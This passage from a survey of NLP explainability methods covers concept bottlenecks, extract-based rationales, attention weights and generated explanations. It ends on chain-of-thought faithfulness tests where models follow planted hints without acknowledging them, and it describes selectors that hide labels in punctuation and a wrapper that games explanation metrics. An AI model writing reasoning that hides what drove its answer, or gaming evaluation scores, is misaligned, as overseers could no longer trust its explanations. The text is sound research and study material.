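A concept bottleneck with a linear final layer meets the nativeness condition by design, since every prediction uses the concept scores. Its agreement is also exact for edits to the scores themselves, because anyone can calculate what each score contributes. Whether it meets the other three conditions depends on how it was trained.

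### Do the names fit?

For word vectors, the usual check is the word-intrusion test. The tester takes four of the highest-scoring words on a dimension, adds a word that doesn't belong, and asks which one is the intruder. Bourgeade's example is a dimension with the words "pius", "pope", "diocese" and "bishops". Bourgeade considers the standard test too easy, because an intruder such as "baseline" is obvious. In a harder variant, the intruder comes from a related dimension, such as "judaism", so the dimension has to be about the Catholic clergy rather than religion in general to pass. With ordinary dense vectors, accuracy was close to chance, which is 20 per cent for five words. Passing the test shows that a dimension has a coherent theme, but a classifier may still use that theme in an unexpected way.

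Sun and colleagues asked crowd workers to rate, from 1 to 5, how well a concept's name matched the texts that scored highest on it. Three workers answered each question. Their design averaged 4.12, compared with 2.75 for a rival design that learned from only 1,000 labelled texts per dataset. On short film reviews the two designs tied at 3.47. Workers saw only top-scoring texts, so the ratings don't show how often a text that contains the concept gets a low score.

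Steerling's names went through a two-stage study. Nine people first saw only the words most typical of the passages labelled with a concept, and tried to name it themselves. They judged that the words formed a recognisable concept in 55 per cent of cases and were incoherent or noisy in 17 per cent. Eight people then rated several possible names for 34 of the concepts without knowing where each name came from:

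| Origin of the name | Average rating (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Steerling's concept list | 3.98 |
| Another participant | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A neighbouring concept in a subject catalogue | 2.08 |

People therefore accept the names as descriptions of the labelled passages. That does not show that Steerling's internal scores match the names. The labels it learned from are only moderately accurate. A language model judged 4.93 million of them on new passages, and their average relevance was 2.94 out of 5. The labels also apply to whole passages, so most of the training gave the model no information about which words expressed a concept. Only four short phases late in training used labels for individual tokens. To check the finished model, Madsen and colleagues listed the tokens that each concept's vector promotes most and had a language model compare them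 with the concept's name. The average score was 3.77 out of 5, and 3.81 after Steerling had learned to follow instructions.

### Hidden information in the scores

A concept score can carry information beyond the concept it is named for. Suppose a film-review classifier has only two concepts, "acting" and "plot", and a reviewer praises only the special effects. If training rewards correct verdicts, the network may learn to raise the "acting" score for such reviews, because it has no other way to reach "positive". The verdict is then correct, but readers of the explanation will think the reviewer liked the acting. Researchers call this concept leakage. Madsen and colleagues give the example of a "sports" score that also encodes gender. Editing that score still changes the output by exactly the calculated amount, so checking the arithmetic cannot reveal the leak.

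One precaution is to train the concept scores separately from the final layer, so that errors in the verdict never adjust them. Sun and colleagues' classifier follows this order, but the correction in step 3 still lets the class labels influence the scores. If "generous portion sizes" is on the list for positive reviews, a negative review that praises the portions gets a target of zero for it, so the network learns a score closer to "generous portions in a positive review". Some of the 3.5 points of accuracy gained from the correction may therefore come from the class labels rather than from better concepts. The scores don't simply copy the verdict, though. In one review that the classifier called negative because of high prices, "generous portion sizes" and "amazing flavors" still counted in the restaurant's favour.

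Steerling's training began with the correct concept labels in place of the model's own scores. Madsen and colleagues gradually phased out the labels, since none are available once people use the model. Training the model to predict words can then push extra information into the scores. They measured how much the named and unnamed parts overlap, and the value, where lower is better, was 1.91 after the main training, 1.55 after a further stage and 2.86 after instruction training. This does not measure leakage, because a "sports" score could encode gender without any overlap if the unnamed part contained nothing about gender. A more direct test would be to try to predict gender from the "sports" score across texts with the same amount of sports content.

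Information can also bypass the named concepts. In Sun and colleagues' text generator, the unnamed neurons could also learn a text's topic, so the output might not depend on the topic scores. To prevent this, they trained a small classifier to recover the topic from the unnamed neurons, while training those neurons to make the classifier fail. They then set one topic's score to a high value and checked whether the generated text was about that topic. It was for 85 per cent of news texts and 76 per cent of encyclopedia texts with the extra training, but for only 52 and 21 per cent without it. Yet the topic scores identified the topic of existing texts equally well in both versions, which shows that a score can be accurate and still have little influence on what the model writes.

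### Does an edit change the output as expected?

In a classifier with a linear final layer, setting a concept's score to zero removes exactly that concept's contribution, but the edit may affect the wrong texts. When Sun and colleagues removed "overpriced" from their Yelp classifier, 2,726 test reviews changed from negative to positive. A separate language model found a clear complaint about prices in 2,162 of them (79 per cent). In the other 564, either that model missed the complaint or the "overpriced" score reflected something else.

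Steerling's formula predicts the effect of an edit on the logits for one token, provided that the edit is made in the final vector. To influence a longer text, Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector in earlier layers as well, and the formula doesn't cover what those layers do with it. They tested 72 random concepts and had a language model rate the results from 0 to 2:

| Method | Presence of the concept | Quality of the text |
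|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 0.03 | 1.11 |
| Naming and describing the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 |
| Adding the concept's vector | 1.07 | 0.97 |
| Adding the vector, after further training that included such edits | 1.25 | 1.06 |

Concepts built into a model are not automatically reliable controls. Before the further training, roughly a third of the concepts never became active, however strongly the researchers added the concepts' vectors. Madsen and colleagues attribute this to a failure of validity, because the model's earlier training had not included such edits. The further training helped, but the text was still less fluent than with an ordinary prompt.

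A more demanding check is to use an explanation to predict a mistake that nobody has observed yet. Gao and colleagues did this with the circuit that closes lists in Python, where a list inside another list needs two closing brackets. The circuit produces a signal at every opening bracket, averages it over the preceding text, and writes two closing brackets if the average is high enough. Longer text lowers the average, so the circuit should fail on long nested lists. The complete model did fail on them, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. This is good evidence that the circuit was described correctly, at least for this task.

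### How much stays unreadable

The three parts of Steerling's final vector always add up, but only because ε is defined as the remainder. They would add up just as well if the concepts were random, so the exact sum is not evidence of readability. Madsen and colleagues therefore also report how much of each prediction the concepts account for:

concept contribution = (|k · W(y)| + |u · W(y)|) / (|k · W(y)| + |u · W(y)| + |ε · W(y)|)

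The average concept contribution was 0.88 before instruction training and 0.89 after it. This figure includes both named and unnamed concepts. If a token got 1.0 from named concepts, 3.4 from unnamed ones and 0.6 from the remainder, its concept contribution would be 0.88, even though the named concepts supplied only a fifth of the total.

The layers that calculate the concept scores are also opaque. The concept layer makes up about 4 per cent of Steerling's parameters, and Madsen and colleagues say they don't claim people can understand the whole model. A user can find out that "Mediterranean cuisine" contributed to a word, but not how the network calculated that concept's score.

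Weight-sparse models have no separate opaque part, so the question for them is how many of the individual weights anyone can describe. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, developed an automatic test. They switched off one weight and recorded where in a collection of texts the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote up to 100 short rules for when the weight matters, such as "after a verb of speaking". To score a rule, they switched the weight back on only in the places that the rule picked out:

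recovery = (loss without the weight − loss with the weight on only where the rule applies) / (loss without the weight − loss of the intact model)

A good rule has a recovery close to 1, and switching the weight on everywhere except where the rule applies should recover almost nothing. A rule passed if the first value was at least 0.75, the second was at most 0.25, and the rule applied to no more than half of all positions. The last condition excludes rules like "always".

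| Model | Weights that passed on the text used to write the rule | Weights that passed reliably on ten samples of new text |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's weight-sparse model | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model with the same architecture and stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The fairest comparison is between the two models trained on stories, where the sparse model has about six times as many describable weights. Still, 85 per cent of the non-zero weights in OpenAI's model have no short description that remains accurate on new text. Testing on new text is necessary because almost every rule that seemed to work for Pythia fit only the text it came from. Even a successful rule describes only when a weight matters and leaves what the weight does unexplained.

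### Can people use what they read?

Sokol and Vogt argue that a model's transparency is necessary for people to understand it, but not sufficient. They define explainability as reasoning applied to transparency in a particular context, and that reasoning can be wrong. They cite a 2022 study by Bell and colleagues in which people were shown a drawing of a decision tree and asked to identify the most important feature. People tended to choose the one at the top, which is not necessarily correct. In an extreme case, a tree could first test whether a review is longer than fifty words and then, with the same test on both branches, whether it contains "terrible". The length test would not affect any verdict, even though the whole tree is visible.

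Large models can also be hard to read. Sokol and Vogt cite the classic finding that people can hold about seven items in short-term memory, while a single Steerling prediction can involve 160 concepts. Rudin proposes showing only the relevant part of a large model, as long as that part remains accurate. This works well for a decision tree, where a single path determines the prediction, but less well for a sum, because the many small contributions left out can together outweigh the few shown.

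Asking people which explanation they prefer measures plausibility, not whether they understand the model. Crowd workers preferred the explanations from Sun and colleagues' classifier in 50 per cent of comparisons and those from the rival design in about 29 per cent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* describes a better test, in which people see an input and its explanation and predict the model's output. The choice of inputs matters. For example, given "not good", someone who uses the word-count classifier's weights correctly will predict "positive", while someone who relies on their own understanding of English will predict "negative".

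## Extracts chosen while the model predicts

Weight tables and concept bottlenecks restrict how a model calculates, while select-then-predict models restrict the text used to make the prediction. The selector and the predictor can therefore both be ordinary neural networks.

### How the two parts train together

The selector, which Lei and colleagues call the generator, picks the words, and the predictor, their encoder, receives only those. For each word t, the selector calculates a probability of keeping it. A random draw then turns each probability into a choice z(t), which is 1 for "keep" and 0 for "drop". If the task is to predict a rating, the loss for one draw is:

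loss = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ1 × Σ z(t) + λ2 × Σ |z(t) − z(t−1)|

The second term counts the words in the extract, and the third counts the switches between kept and dropped words. Three neighbouring words in the middle of a review add a penalty of 3λ1 + 2λ2, while three separate words add 3λ1 + 6λ2, so training favours phrases. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) penalises the gap between the extract's length and a target length instead of counting words.

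The yes-or-no choices make training difficult. A neural network normally learns by calculating how a small change in each of its weights would change the loss. But a slightly higher probability of keeping a word usually leads to the same choice, so the loss doesn't change at all. Averaging over every possible extract would solve this, but a typical beer review in Lei and colleagues' data has 145 words and therefore 2^145 possible extracts, a number with 44 digits. They estimated the average from samples:

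slope of the average loss = average of (loss × slope of log p(z))

Here p(z) is the probability that the selector gives the extract it drew. In practice, the program draws a few extracts from a review, calculates the loss for each, and lowers the probability of the high-loss extracts the most. *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* (2020) warns that these estimates may vary a lot from one sample to the next, because a few draws cover only a small fraction of the possible extracts.

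Many later models use the "Gumbel trick", which adds random noise to the selector's scores and converts them into numbers close to 0 or 1, such as 0.03 or 0.96. *Deriving Machine Attention from Human Rationales* (2018) adopted it for faster and more stable training. *Learn from A Rationalist* uses the "straight-through" version, in which the predictor receives the rounded choices but training calculates slopes from the unrounded numbers.

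Lei and colleagues tested their model on beer reviews in which people had marked the sentences about each aspect. For appearance, 96.3 per cent of the words it selected came from the marked sentences, compared with 80.6 per cent for an attention model and 38.3 per cent for a linear classifier. The extracts contained about 14 per cent of the text. According to *Learning with Latent Structures in Natural Language Processing* (2022), the predictions were about as good as with the full text.

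### What the design guarantees

In a select-then-predict model, the predictor receives only the selected text, so unselected text can't contribute to the prediction. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (2021) calls this guarantee "certification of exclusion". Post hoc methods don't offer it, so some researchers use select-then-predict models to test them.

The guarantee covers the predictor but not the whole model. The selector reads the full text, so a dropped word can still change the label by changing which words the selector keeps. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) give a medical example in *Have We Learned to Explain?*. A blood test for troponin, a sign of heart injury, can determine which scan is useful for judging a patient's risk. A selector can read the troponin value and pass on only the relevant scan, so the extract omits a value that affected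 every prediction.

Jethani and colleagues prove that joint training favours such omissions, because each extra item in the extract adds to the loss. They also tested three jointly trained methods on three artificial datasets from earlier work, in which one number determined which of the others mattered. The methods selected that number in only 24 to 62 per cent of cases, although it was relevant in every case.

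### A full stop for "positive"

The selector can also make the whole decision itself and use the extract to pass the answer on. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, describe a selector that keeps a full stop if the answer is "positive" and a comma if it is "negative". Suppose every review contains one of each:

| Review | Extract | Predicted label |
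|---|---|---|
| "Warm, funny and well acted." | "." | Positive |
| "Slow, loud and badly acted." | "," | Negative |

The predictor only has to learn two rules, and it makes no mistakes as long as the selector classifies correctly. With λ1 and λ2 both set to 0.01 and punctuation marks counted as words, the full stop has a penalty of 0.02, because it is one item with one switch before it. The penalty is 0.03 for the comma and 0.04 for the phrase "well acted", so training pushes the selector toward the punctuation even if both extracts lead to equally good predictions. A single word such as "funny" would have a penalty no higher than the comma's, but it also appears in some negative reviews, so it is less reliable than the punctuation code.

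The guarantee still holds here, since the predictor used only the full stop. But a reader learns nothing about why the review is positive. Every review in the data has a full stop, so only the selector's choice links it to the positive label.

Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and has at least as many parts as there are labels, the model with the lowest loss selects at most one part. The part itself can be meaningless, because the predictor usually also receives its position, which can encode the label. In an experiment with images of handwritten digits, one jointly trained method reached 96.0 per cent accuracy from a single pixel per image.

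To detect such codes, they trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on inputs with random parts hidden. The selector's choices aren't used in its training, so it can't learn a code that depends on them. Given the same single pixels, it identified only 11.4 per cent of the digits, close to the 10 per cent expected from guessing. It would be right half the time with the punctuation code above.

*Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) defines the problem more generally, using conditional dependence. An extract encodes the answer if knowing that the selector chose these words helps to predict the label beyond knowing that the text contains them. An extract that doesn't encode the answer must therefore include all the informative words that influenced the selection. Puli and colleagues also found encoding in explanations generated by a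 language model, so joint training is not the only cause.

*Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* (Liu, Niu and colleagues, 2025) gives a real case of the punctuation example, a beer review for which a model of Lei and colleagues' design correctly predicted a positive rating for appearance and gave "." as its extract. Liu and colleagues picked this review for effect, but they also ran a broader test. They trained a selector solely to keep about 10 per cent of each review, not to help the predictor. A predictor trained on these essentially random fragments reached about 95 per cent accuracy. A predictor trained on full reviews reached only about 58 per cent on the same fragments, so they contained little sentiment. The high accuracy did not carry over well to new reviews, which suggests that the first predictor had partly memorised its training data. Even so, feedback from such a predictor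 does little to push a selector towards better words.

### Two parts that lock each other in

Training can also get stuck on a poor extract without any code. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* explains this with a text of two sentences, A and B, where A is more informative. Suppose the selector happens to choose B at the start. The predictor then learns to use B and gets no practice with A. If the selector tries A, the predictions get worse, so it returns to B. The losses might look like this:

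| | Predictor trained on A | Predictor trained on B |
|---|---|---|
| Selector chooses A | 1 | 10 |
| Selector chooses B | 20 | 2 |

The best combination of selector and predictor has a loss of 1. From the combination with a loss of 2, changing only the selector raises the loss to 10 and changing only the predictor raises it to 20, so both would have to change at once to reach the best combination without first raising the loss.

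The paper proves that this is a general feature of the design. If the predictor is always the best one for the current selector, the loss is a concave function of the selector's probabilities. With two sentences, the graph of the loss bulges upwards between "always B" and "always A", so either end can be a local minimum, where any small change in the probabilities increases the loss.

Its remedy, called A2R, adds a second predictor during training. This predictor receives both sentences, each multiplied by a weight, so it keeps learning about A even when the selector prefers B. The selector also has to keep the two predictors' results close. Developers discard the second predictor after training, and the guarantee about unselected words still holds. A2R produced better extracts in the paper's own experiments but did less well in a later comparison, described below.

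### Remedies and what they give up

Jethani and colleagues designed REAL-X to prevent encoding. It trains the predictor only on inputs with random parts hidden, then fits the selector to it. The predictor never learns a code, so using one doesn't help the selector. On the handwritten digits, REAL-X's accuracy was 93.8 per cent, and EVAL-X still identified 86.7 per cent of the digits from the selected pixels. They tested REAL-X on artificial data and images, not on text.

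In text, a selector can encode the answer by choosing words that fit it. Hsia and colleagues had an ordinary classifier label film reviews, then took from each review the ten words most typical of the predicted label in the training data. The procedure uses nothing from the classifier except that label, so the extract can't explain how the classifier decided. Yet EVAL-X classified 83.7 per cent of the reviews correctly from these words, compared with the classifier's 92.5 per cent on full reviews, and the drop was too small for EVAL-X to flag the extracts. EVAL-X can detect a code made of meaningless full stops, but it can miss one made of words like "superb" and "dull".

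Liu and colleagues add a third network, an attacker, that searches a review for words that make the predictor give the wrong label. In the punctuation example, it would pick the full stop from a negative review. Training then teaches the predictor to treat the attacker's words as uninformative by giving each label a probability of 0.5, so the code stops working. The attacker might also pick genuine praise from a mostly negative review. Liu and colleagues argue that this does limited harm, because praise is more common in positive reviews and the predictor will still label it positive with a probability of at least 0.75.

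They compared the extracts with words that people had marked, using the F1 score, which combines the share of selected words that people had marked with the share of marked words that the model selected. With extracts of about 10 per cent of the text, the attacker raised the score for beer appearance from 48.8 to 57.8 out of 100. It improved Lei and colleagues' design in all nine beer-review settings, by 0.9 to 9.0 points. They ran each text experiment with only one random seed, so the smallest gains could be due to chance.

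Brinner and Zarrieß (2025), in *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training*, take a different approach and let the classifier read the whole text:

1. A single network predicts the label from the full text and gives each word a score between 0 and 1 for each class.
2. The program blends the vectors of low-scoring words into a neutral background, which leaves a text with only the supposed evidence. It also makes the opposite version, with the evidence blended out.
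3. The network classifies both versions. Training adjusts the word scores so that the first version gets the correct label and the second does not.
4. The program does not train the network to classify the altered versions better, so the scores should adapt to the classifier and not the other way round.

The choices are no longer yes or no, which avoids the sampling problem. They compared the method with earlier designs on film reviews:

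| Method | Classification F1 | Agreement with people (F1) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lei and colleagues' design | 0.930 | 0.449 | −0.024 | 0.210 |
| The same with a third network that predicts from the dropped words | 0.955 | 0.422 | 0.003 | 0.354 |
| A2R | 0.955 | 0.433 | 0.109 | 0.320 |
| LIME on an ordinary classifier | 0.965 | 0.361 | 0.005 | 0.603 |
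| Brinner and Zarrieß | 0.975 | 0.466 | −0.029 | 0.851 |

On a harder task with scientific abstracts, A2R's classification score was 0.654, compared with 0.753 for Lei and colleagues' design and 0.777 for the new method.

The new method has the best score in every column, but its classifier reads every word, so it loses the guarantee that the label depends only on the extract. The word scores are a by-product of the prediction, and changing them would not change the label, so the method does not fully meet the definition of an ad hoc explanation. Its training also rewards almost exactly what sufficiency and comprehensiveness measure, and the scores and labels come from the same network, so step 4 separates them only partly. The low comprehensiveness of the older designs is also hard to interpret, because their predictors learned only from extracts and the leftover text is unlike their training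 data.

### Attention weights as explanations

Attention is a softer form of selection that many networks use anyway. In a simple attention classifier, the network calculates a vector h(i) for each word position i and a positive weight α(i), and the weights add up to 1. The final layer receives only the weighted average:

c = Σ α(i) × h(i)

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested whether the weight α(i) measures the importance of word i. In the first of two tests, they compared the weights with two other measures of importance, the effect of deleting each word and the gradient, which is how strongly the output responds to a small change in a word's vector. According to *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023), the weights did not consistently agree with either measure, though the two measures agreed well with each other.

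Second, they kept the trained network and changed only the weights. They shuffled these weights at random, and also searched for weights that were as different as possible from the originals but left the output almost unchanged, which they found in many cases. If two very different lists of weights lead to the same prediction, it is hard to argue that either list is the reason for it.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected to both tests. Disagreement with other measures proves little unless those measures are correct. In the other test, Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the network that calculates them, then searched for new weights separately for each text. The search showed that someone could insert different weights, but not that a trained network would produce them.

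Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore trained complete networks to imitate an ordinary network's predictions while using attention weights as different as possible from its own. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) points out that they tested this only on classification. In its own experiments, the same training did not produce clearly different weights for question answering or for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. This suggests that how freely the weights can vary depends on the task.

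### Why a weight belongs to a position

Much of this disagreement arises because each vector h(i) usually already contains information from neighbouring words, so a weight on "good" may partly be a weight on the "not" before it.

A small calculation shows the effect. Let each h(i) be a single number, with the sigmoid of c as the probability of "positive". Without mixing, use the values from the word-count classifier, −0.41 for "not" and +2.20 for "good". With mixing, suppose both positions already hold the verdict on the whole phrase:

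| | Value at "not" | Value at "good" | Probability of "negative" with weights 0.1 and 0.9 | Probability of "negative" with weights 0.9 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without mixing | −0.41 | +2.20 | 0.13 | 0.54 |
| With mixing | −2.1 | −2.3 | 0.91 | 0.89 |

Although swapping the weights changes the verdict without mixing, it changes almost nothing with mixing, which is what Jain and Wallace often observed. A user who saw a weight of 0.9 on "good" would conclude that "not" hardly mattered, even though "not" had determined the value at both positions.

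A recurrent network mixes information from different words as it reads. To remove this mixing, Wiegreffe and Pinter gave the network's attention weights to a simpler model that processes each word separately. The simpler model performed better with these weights than with weights it had learned itself. The weights therefore contain useful information about which words matter for the task, but the experiment doesn't show how much each word mattered to the original network.

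Transformers make the problem worse because they mix the vectors again in every layer. Each layer also has several attention "heads", and each head produces a table with one weight for every pair of words. Someone who wants one score per word has to combine these tables, and averaging over every layer can rank the words differently from using only the last layer.

Even without mixing, the weights that predict best may not rank the evidence by how informative it is. *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* uses the same two sentences to show that the loss can be lowest when the less informative sentence has the larger weight. This can happen because the predictor benefits from receiving some of both sentences, and the weights only have to make the combination useful.

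### Training attention to pass the tests

*IvRA* (Xie, Vosoughi and Hassanpour, 2024) tries to make attention a better explanation by training it for that purpose. The method learns how much each feature, head and layer should count in the final word scores. It also adds a term to the training loss for one or more of four goals: sufficiency, comprehensiveness, simulatability and consistency. For simulatability, a second model has to predict the first model's outputs with the help of its explanations. Consistency means that inputs the model treats as similar get similar explanations.

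On film reviews, training for comprehensiveness gave a score of 0.323, compared with 0.115 for ordinary averaged attention and 0.139 for LIME. Training for sufficiency gave 0.040, where low is good, compared with 0.157 and 0.131. Simulatability rose only from 0.911 to 0.944, which is small given the variation between runs. The cost in accuracy depended on the goal:

| Training goal | Film reviews | Whether one sentence follows from another | Question answering |
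|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.4 | 91.2 | 89.9 |
| Sufficiency | 95.2 | 90.3 | 89.4 |
| Simulatability | 95.0 | 89.8 | 89.0 |
| Comprehensiveness | 93.1 | 87.5 | 88.0 |
| Consistency | 87.6 | 84.7 | 79.5 |

Xie and colleagues also trained models for several goals at once. These models scored worse on each goal than a model trained for that goal alone, and consistency conflicted most with the others. This suggests that the four scores don't all measure the same quality, since training for one should then have helped with the rest.

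The gains are hard to interpret because a model can improve these scores either by reporting more accurately which words it uses or by changing how it responds to texts with missing words. Training for comprehensiveness directly rewards a model for doing badly when its top-scoring words are removed, and that response may be unrelated to how it handles complete texts.

Hsia and colleagues show how far the second route can go. They put an ordinary classifier inside a program that first detects whether an input is a complete text, an extract, or a text with its extract removed. The program returns the classifier's normal output for complete texts, full confidence in the label for extracts, and zero confidence for texts without their extract. On film reviews, this raised the comprehensiveness score of attention from 0.18 to 0.89, although the predictions and explanations for complete texts did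 not change. The score for randomly chosen words rose from 0.01 to 0.65, well above the 0.38 that LIME scored without the program.

IvRA contains no such detector, and its explanations did change, so its gains may be partly real, but the scores can't show how much. Hsia and colleagues accept optimising a measure when even the hardest efforts to raise the score produce something useful, as happened with image recognition. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness fail that standard. Once a model has been trained on them, they show only that the training worked, so finding out whether the explanations improved requires a test that the training didn't include.

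### Checks for extracts and attention

A tester can easily verify the guarantee about unselected words by keeping the extract fixed, replacing all the other words and running the predictor again. If the output differs at all, the predictor is receiving more than the extract.

A harder test reruns the selector after the replacement. In the punctuation example, a tester could keep the full stop in "Warm, funny and well acted." and replace the words around it with those of the negative review. The selector would then keep the comma, and the label would flip even though the supposed reason was still in the text. With an extract such as "well acted", most replacements should not change the label. If the replacements are realistic texts, the share of labels that flip indicates how much of the decision happens in the selector.

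An evaluator like EVAL-X and an attacker like Liu and colleagues' can both expose meaningless codes. But both can be fooled by a selector that chooses a label first and then picks words typical of it, so passing these tests is necessary but not sufficient. Training the selector several times from different random starting points can reveal locking, because a selector that settles on different sentences each time can't have found the best extract every time.

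Accuracy is a poor check on the extracts. In Liu and colleagues' experiments on hotel reviews about service, Lei and colleagues' design was 97.5 per cent accurate, but its extracts scored only 33.5 out of 100 for agreement with the words people had marked. Low agreement is a sign that the extracts may be meaningless, but high agreement shows only that they are plausible, and the typical-word trick can also produce plausible extracts.

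A test of attention should change the words as well as the weights, because changing a word also changes what the network stores at every other position. If replacing a highly weighted word doesn't affect the output, but replacing a word with almost no weight reverses it, the weights are not a reliable guide to that prediction.

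## Explanations the model writes itself

A written explanation can state that "not" reverses "good" in the phrase "not good", while an extract can only repeat words from the input. A written explanation can also add facts that the input leaves out. It is easier to read than an extract but harder to verify, because a model can give a reason that had no part in its prediction. Whether the explanation could have influenced the prediction depends partly on when the model wrote it.

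### Which comes first, the label or the explanation

| Order | What the label depends on | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| Explain, then predict | The explanation, and in some designs the input as well | Ad hoc |
| Predict, then explain | The input only | Post hoc |
| Both at once, from the same internal vectors | The input only | Ad hoc in its timing, but the label doesn't depend on it |

A single language model can produce both ad hoc and post hoc explanations. If a user asks it to reason before answering, the reasoning is ad hoc, but if the user asks it to answer first and then justify the answer, the justification is post hoc.

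In joint training, the explanations in the training data help shape the classifier, but the explanation that the trained network writes for an input does not affect that input's label.

### Learning from 570,000 human explanations

Camburu, Rocktäschel and colleagues (2018), in *e-SNLI*, compared the two sequential orders on SNLI, a dataset in which each example has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. The label is "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if it rules the hypothesis out, and "neutral" if it does neither. In one example, the premise describes an adult holding a stick, the hypothesis describes the adult walking away empty-handed, and the explanation for "contradiction" is "Holds a stick implies using hands so it is not empty-handed."

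Crowd workers wrote about 570,000 such explanations. They saw each pair with its correct label, highlighted the words that mattered, and then had to use at least half of those words in their explanation. Some workers just filled in a template such as "Just because [premise] doesn't mean [hypothesis]", so the 11 per cent of explanations that resembled a template were rewritten. The researchers graded a sample of 1,000 by hand and still found an error rate of 9.6 per cent.

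Training a network to imitate human explanations teaches it to write plausible explanations, not faithful ones. Still, a correct explanation is better evidence than a correct label that the network isn't just relying on shortcuts in the dataset. When Camburu and colleagues trained networks on the hypothesis alone, these shortcuts were enough to get 66 of 100 test labels right, but the networks produced fewer than 7 correct explanations.

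To produce both outputs, they added a text generator to an existing classifier. The generator received the classifier's vectors and the predicted label, and training minimised a weighted sum:

loss = α × label loss + (1 − α) × explanation loss

An α of 0.6 gave the best label accuracy. In the opposite design, one network wrote an explanation from the two sentences, and a separately trained network predicted the label from the explanation alone.

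| Design | Label accuracy | Correct explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 84.0% | None produced |
| Label, then explanation | 84.0% | 34.7% |
| Explanation, then label | 81.6% | 49.8% |
| Explanation, then label, with attention | 81.7% | 64.3% |

Writing the explanation before the label lowered accuracy by about two points compared with giving the label first, but produced much better explanations. The order may not explain all of the improvement. Camburu and colleagues chose the settings for the label-first design by its label accuracy and those for the two explanation-first designs by the quality of their text, and adding attention separately brought a large further gain.

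They conclude that a correct label from the explanation-first design deserves more trust, because the model is more likely to have reached it for the right reasons. The design does guarantee that the label depends on the explanation, but the explanation's wording can reveal the label, as the full stop did for film reviews. Their second network identified the correct label from a human explanation in 96.8 per cent of cases without seeing either sentence. People tend to write "does not imply" for neutral pairs, for example, so a generator that has learned to do the same can lead the second network to the right label even with a bad reason. This seems to happen often. The attention version got 82 per cent of labels right but only 64 per cent of explanations, so many of its correct labels came from wrong or incomplete explanations.

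Bourgeade tried the same task with three variants of BART, a transformer with one part that processes text and another that generates it. JointSmpl obtains the label with a single linear layer, JointAux uses RoBERTa for this step, and ExplAsGen generates the label as part of the text. People then compared pairs of outputs for fluency, coverage of the relevant details, and usefulness in understanding the decision. Such outputs can be hard to judge. *Explaining semantic representations in natural language processing* (Muller and Bourgeade, 2022) includes two where the one with the correct label has the worse reason. In the premise, a yellow dog is running in a field near a mountain. In the hypothesis, it is going to the vet, and the dataset's label is "contradiction". One output gives that label "because running and going are not the same". The other answers "neutral", because a dog running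 in a field doesn't indicate that it is going to the vet.

Larger networks can generate explanations with almost no loss of accuracy. E-BART, a different BART model in *In Crowd Veritas* (2025), reached 90.1 per cent while generating explanations, and Muller and Bourgeade put the best pure classifier at about 92 per cent. The quality of the explanations is harder to score automatically. E-BART's scored 32.7 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a text shares with reference texts. Camburu and colleagues found that human explanations score only 22.5 against each other, and rejected BLEU as unreliable for this task. None of these scores measures faithfulness, which Bourgeade considers hard to guarantee for generated explanations.

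### Chain of thought

Current language models can explain themselves without a dataset like e-SNLI. They write a chain of thought, often pages long, and then an answer. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this with reinforcement learning, which samples many responses and makes those that earn a high reward more likely. The reward usually depends on the final answer. This is the explain-then-predict order, except that a language model still has the question as input when it writes the answer, while Camburu and colleagues' label network received only the explanation. The language model's answer therefore may not depend on its written reasoning.

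A transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how many calculations it can do one after another before it produces the next token. If a problem needs more steps than that, the model has to write down an intermediate result and read it back in. The answer then depends on the text, as a person's long multiplication depends on the figures on the paper. On an easy question, the model may compute the answer before it writes anything. The reasoning it writes then has no effect on the answer, but it can look the same as reasoning that does.

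*Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) mentions a design by Lyu and colleagues that forces the answer to depend on the text the model writes. The model translates the question into a computer program, and an ordinary interpreter runs the program to get the answer. Anyone can check how the program leads to the answer, but not why the model wrote that program. The approach works only for questions that can be expressed in code.

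For ordinary prose, researchers have to test the dependence. In symbols, they compare

P(answer | question, reasoning) and P(answer | question, altered reasoning)

If altering the reasoning never changes the probability of the answer, the answer doesn't depend on the reasoning. Researchers can also alter the question or the network's weights and check whether the reasoning accounts for the result.

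### Planting a hint

The best-known test changes the question, so that the experimenter knows one true cause of the answer:

1. Ask a multiple-choice question and record the answer, for example B.
2. Ask it again with a hint that points to C, such as a remark that an expert favours C.
3. If the answer changes to C, check whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

acknowledgement rate = changed answers whose reasoning acknowledges the hint / all changed answers

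Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). In one version, they put worked examples before the question, with the options reordered so that the correct answer in every example was A. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then chose A more often. Across all the biases tested, accuracy fell by up to 36 percentage points. Only one of the 426 explanations for answers that followed a bias mentioned it. The others argued for the wrong option on its merits.

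Those models had no special training in reasoning. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic repeated the test on reasoning models in 2025 with six kinds of hint. Some were opinions of the user or patterns in earlier answers, and others were answers hidden in the question's metadata or in code for grading it. Young used the same six kinds on 12 models whose weights anyone can download:

| Model | Study | Acknowledgement rate |
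|---|---|---|
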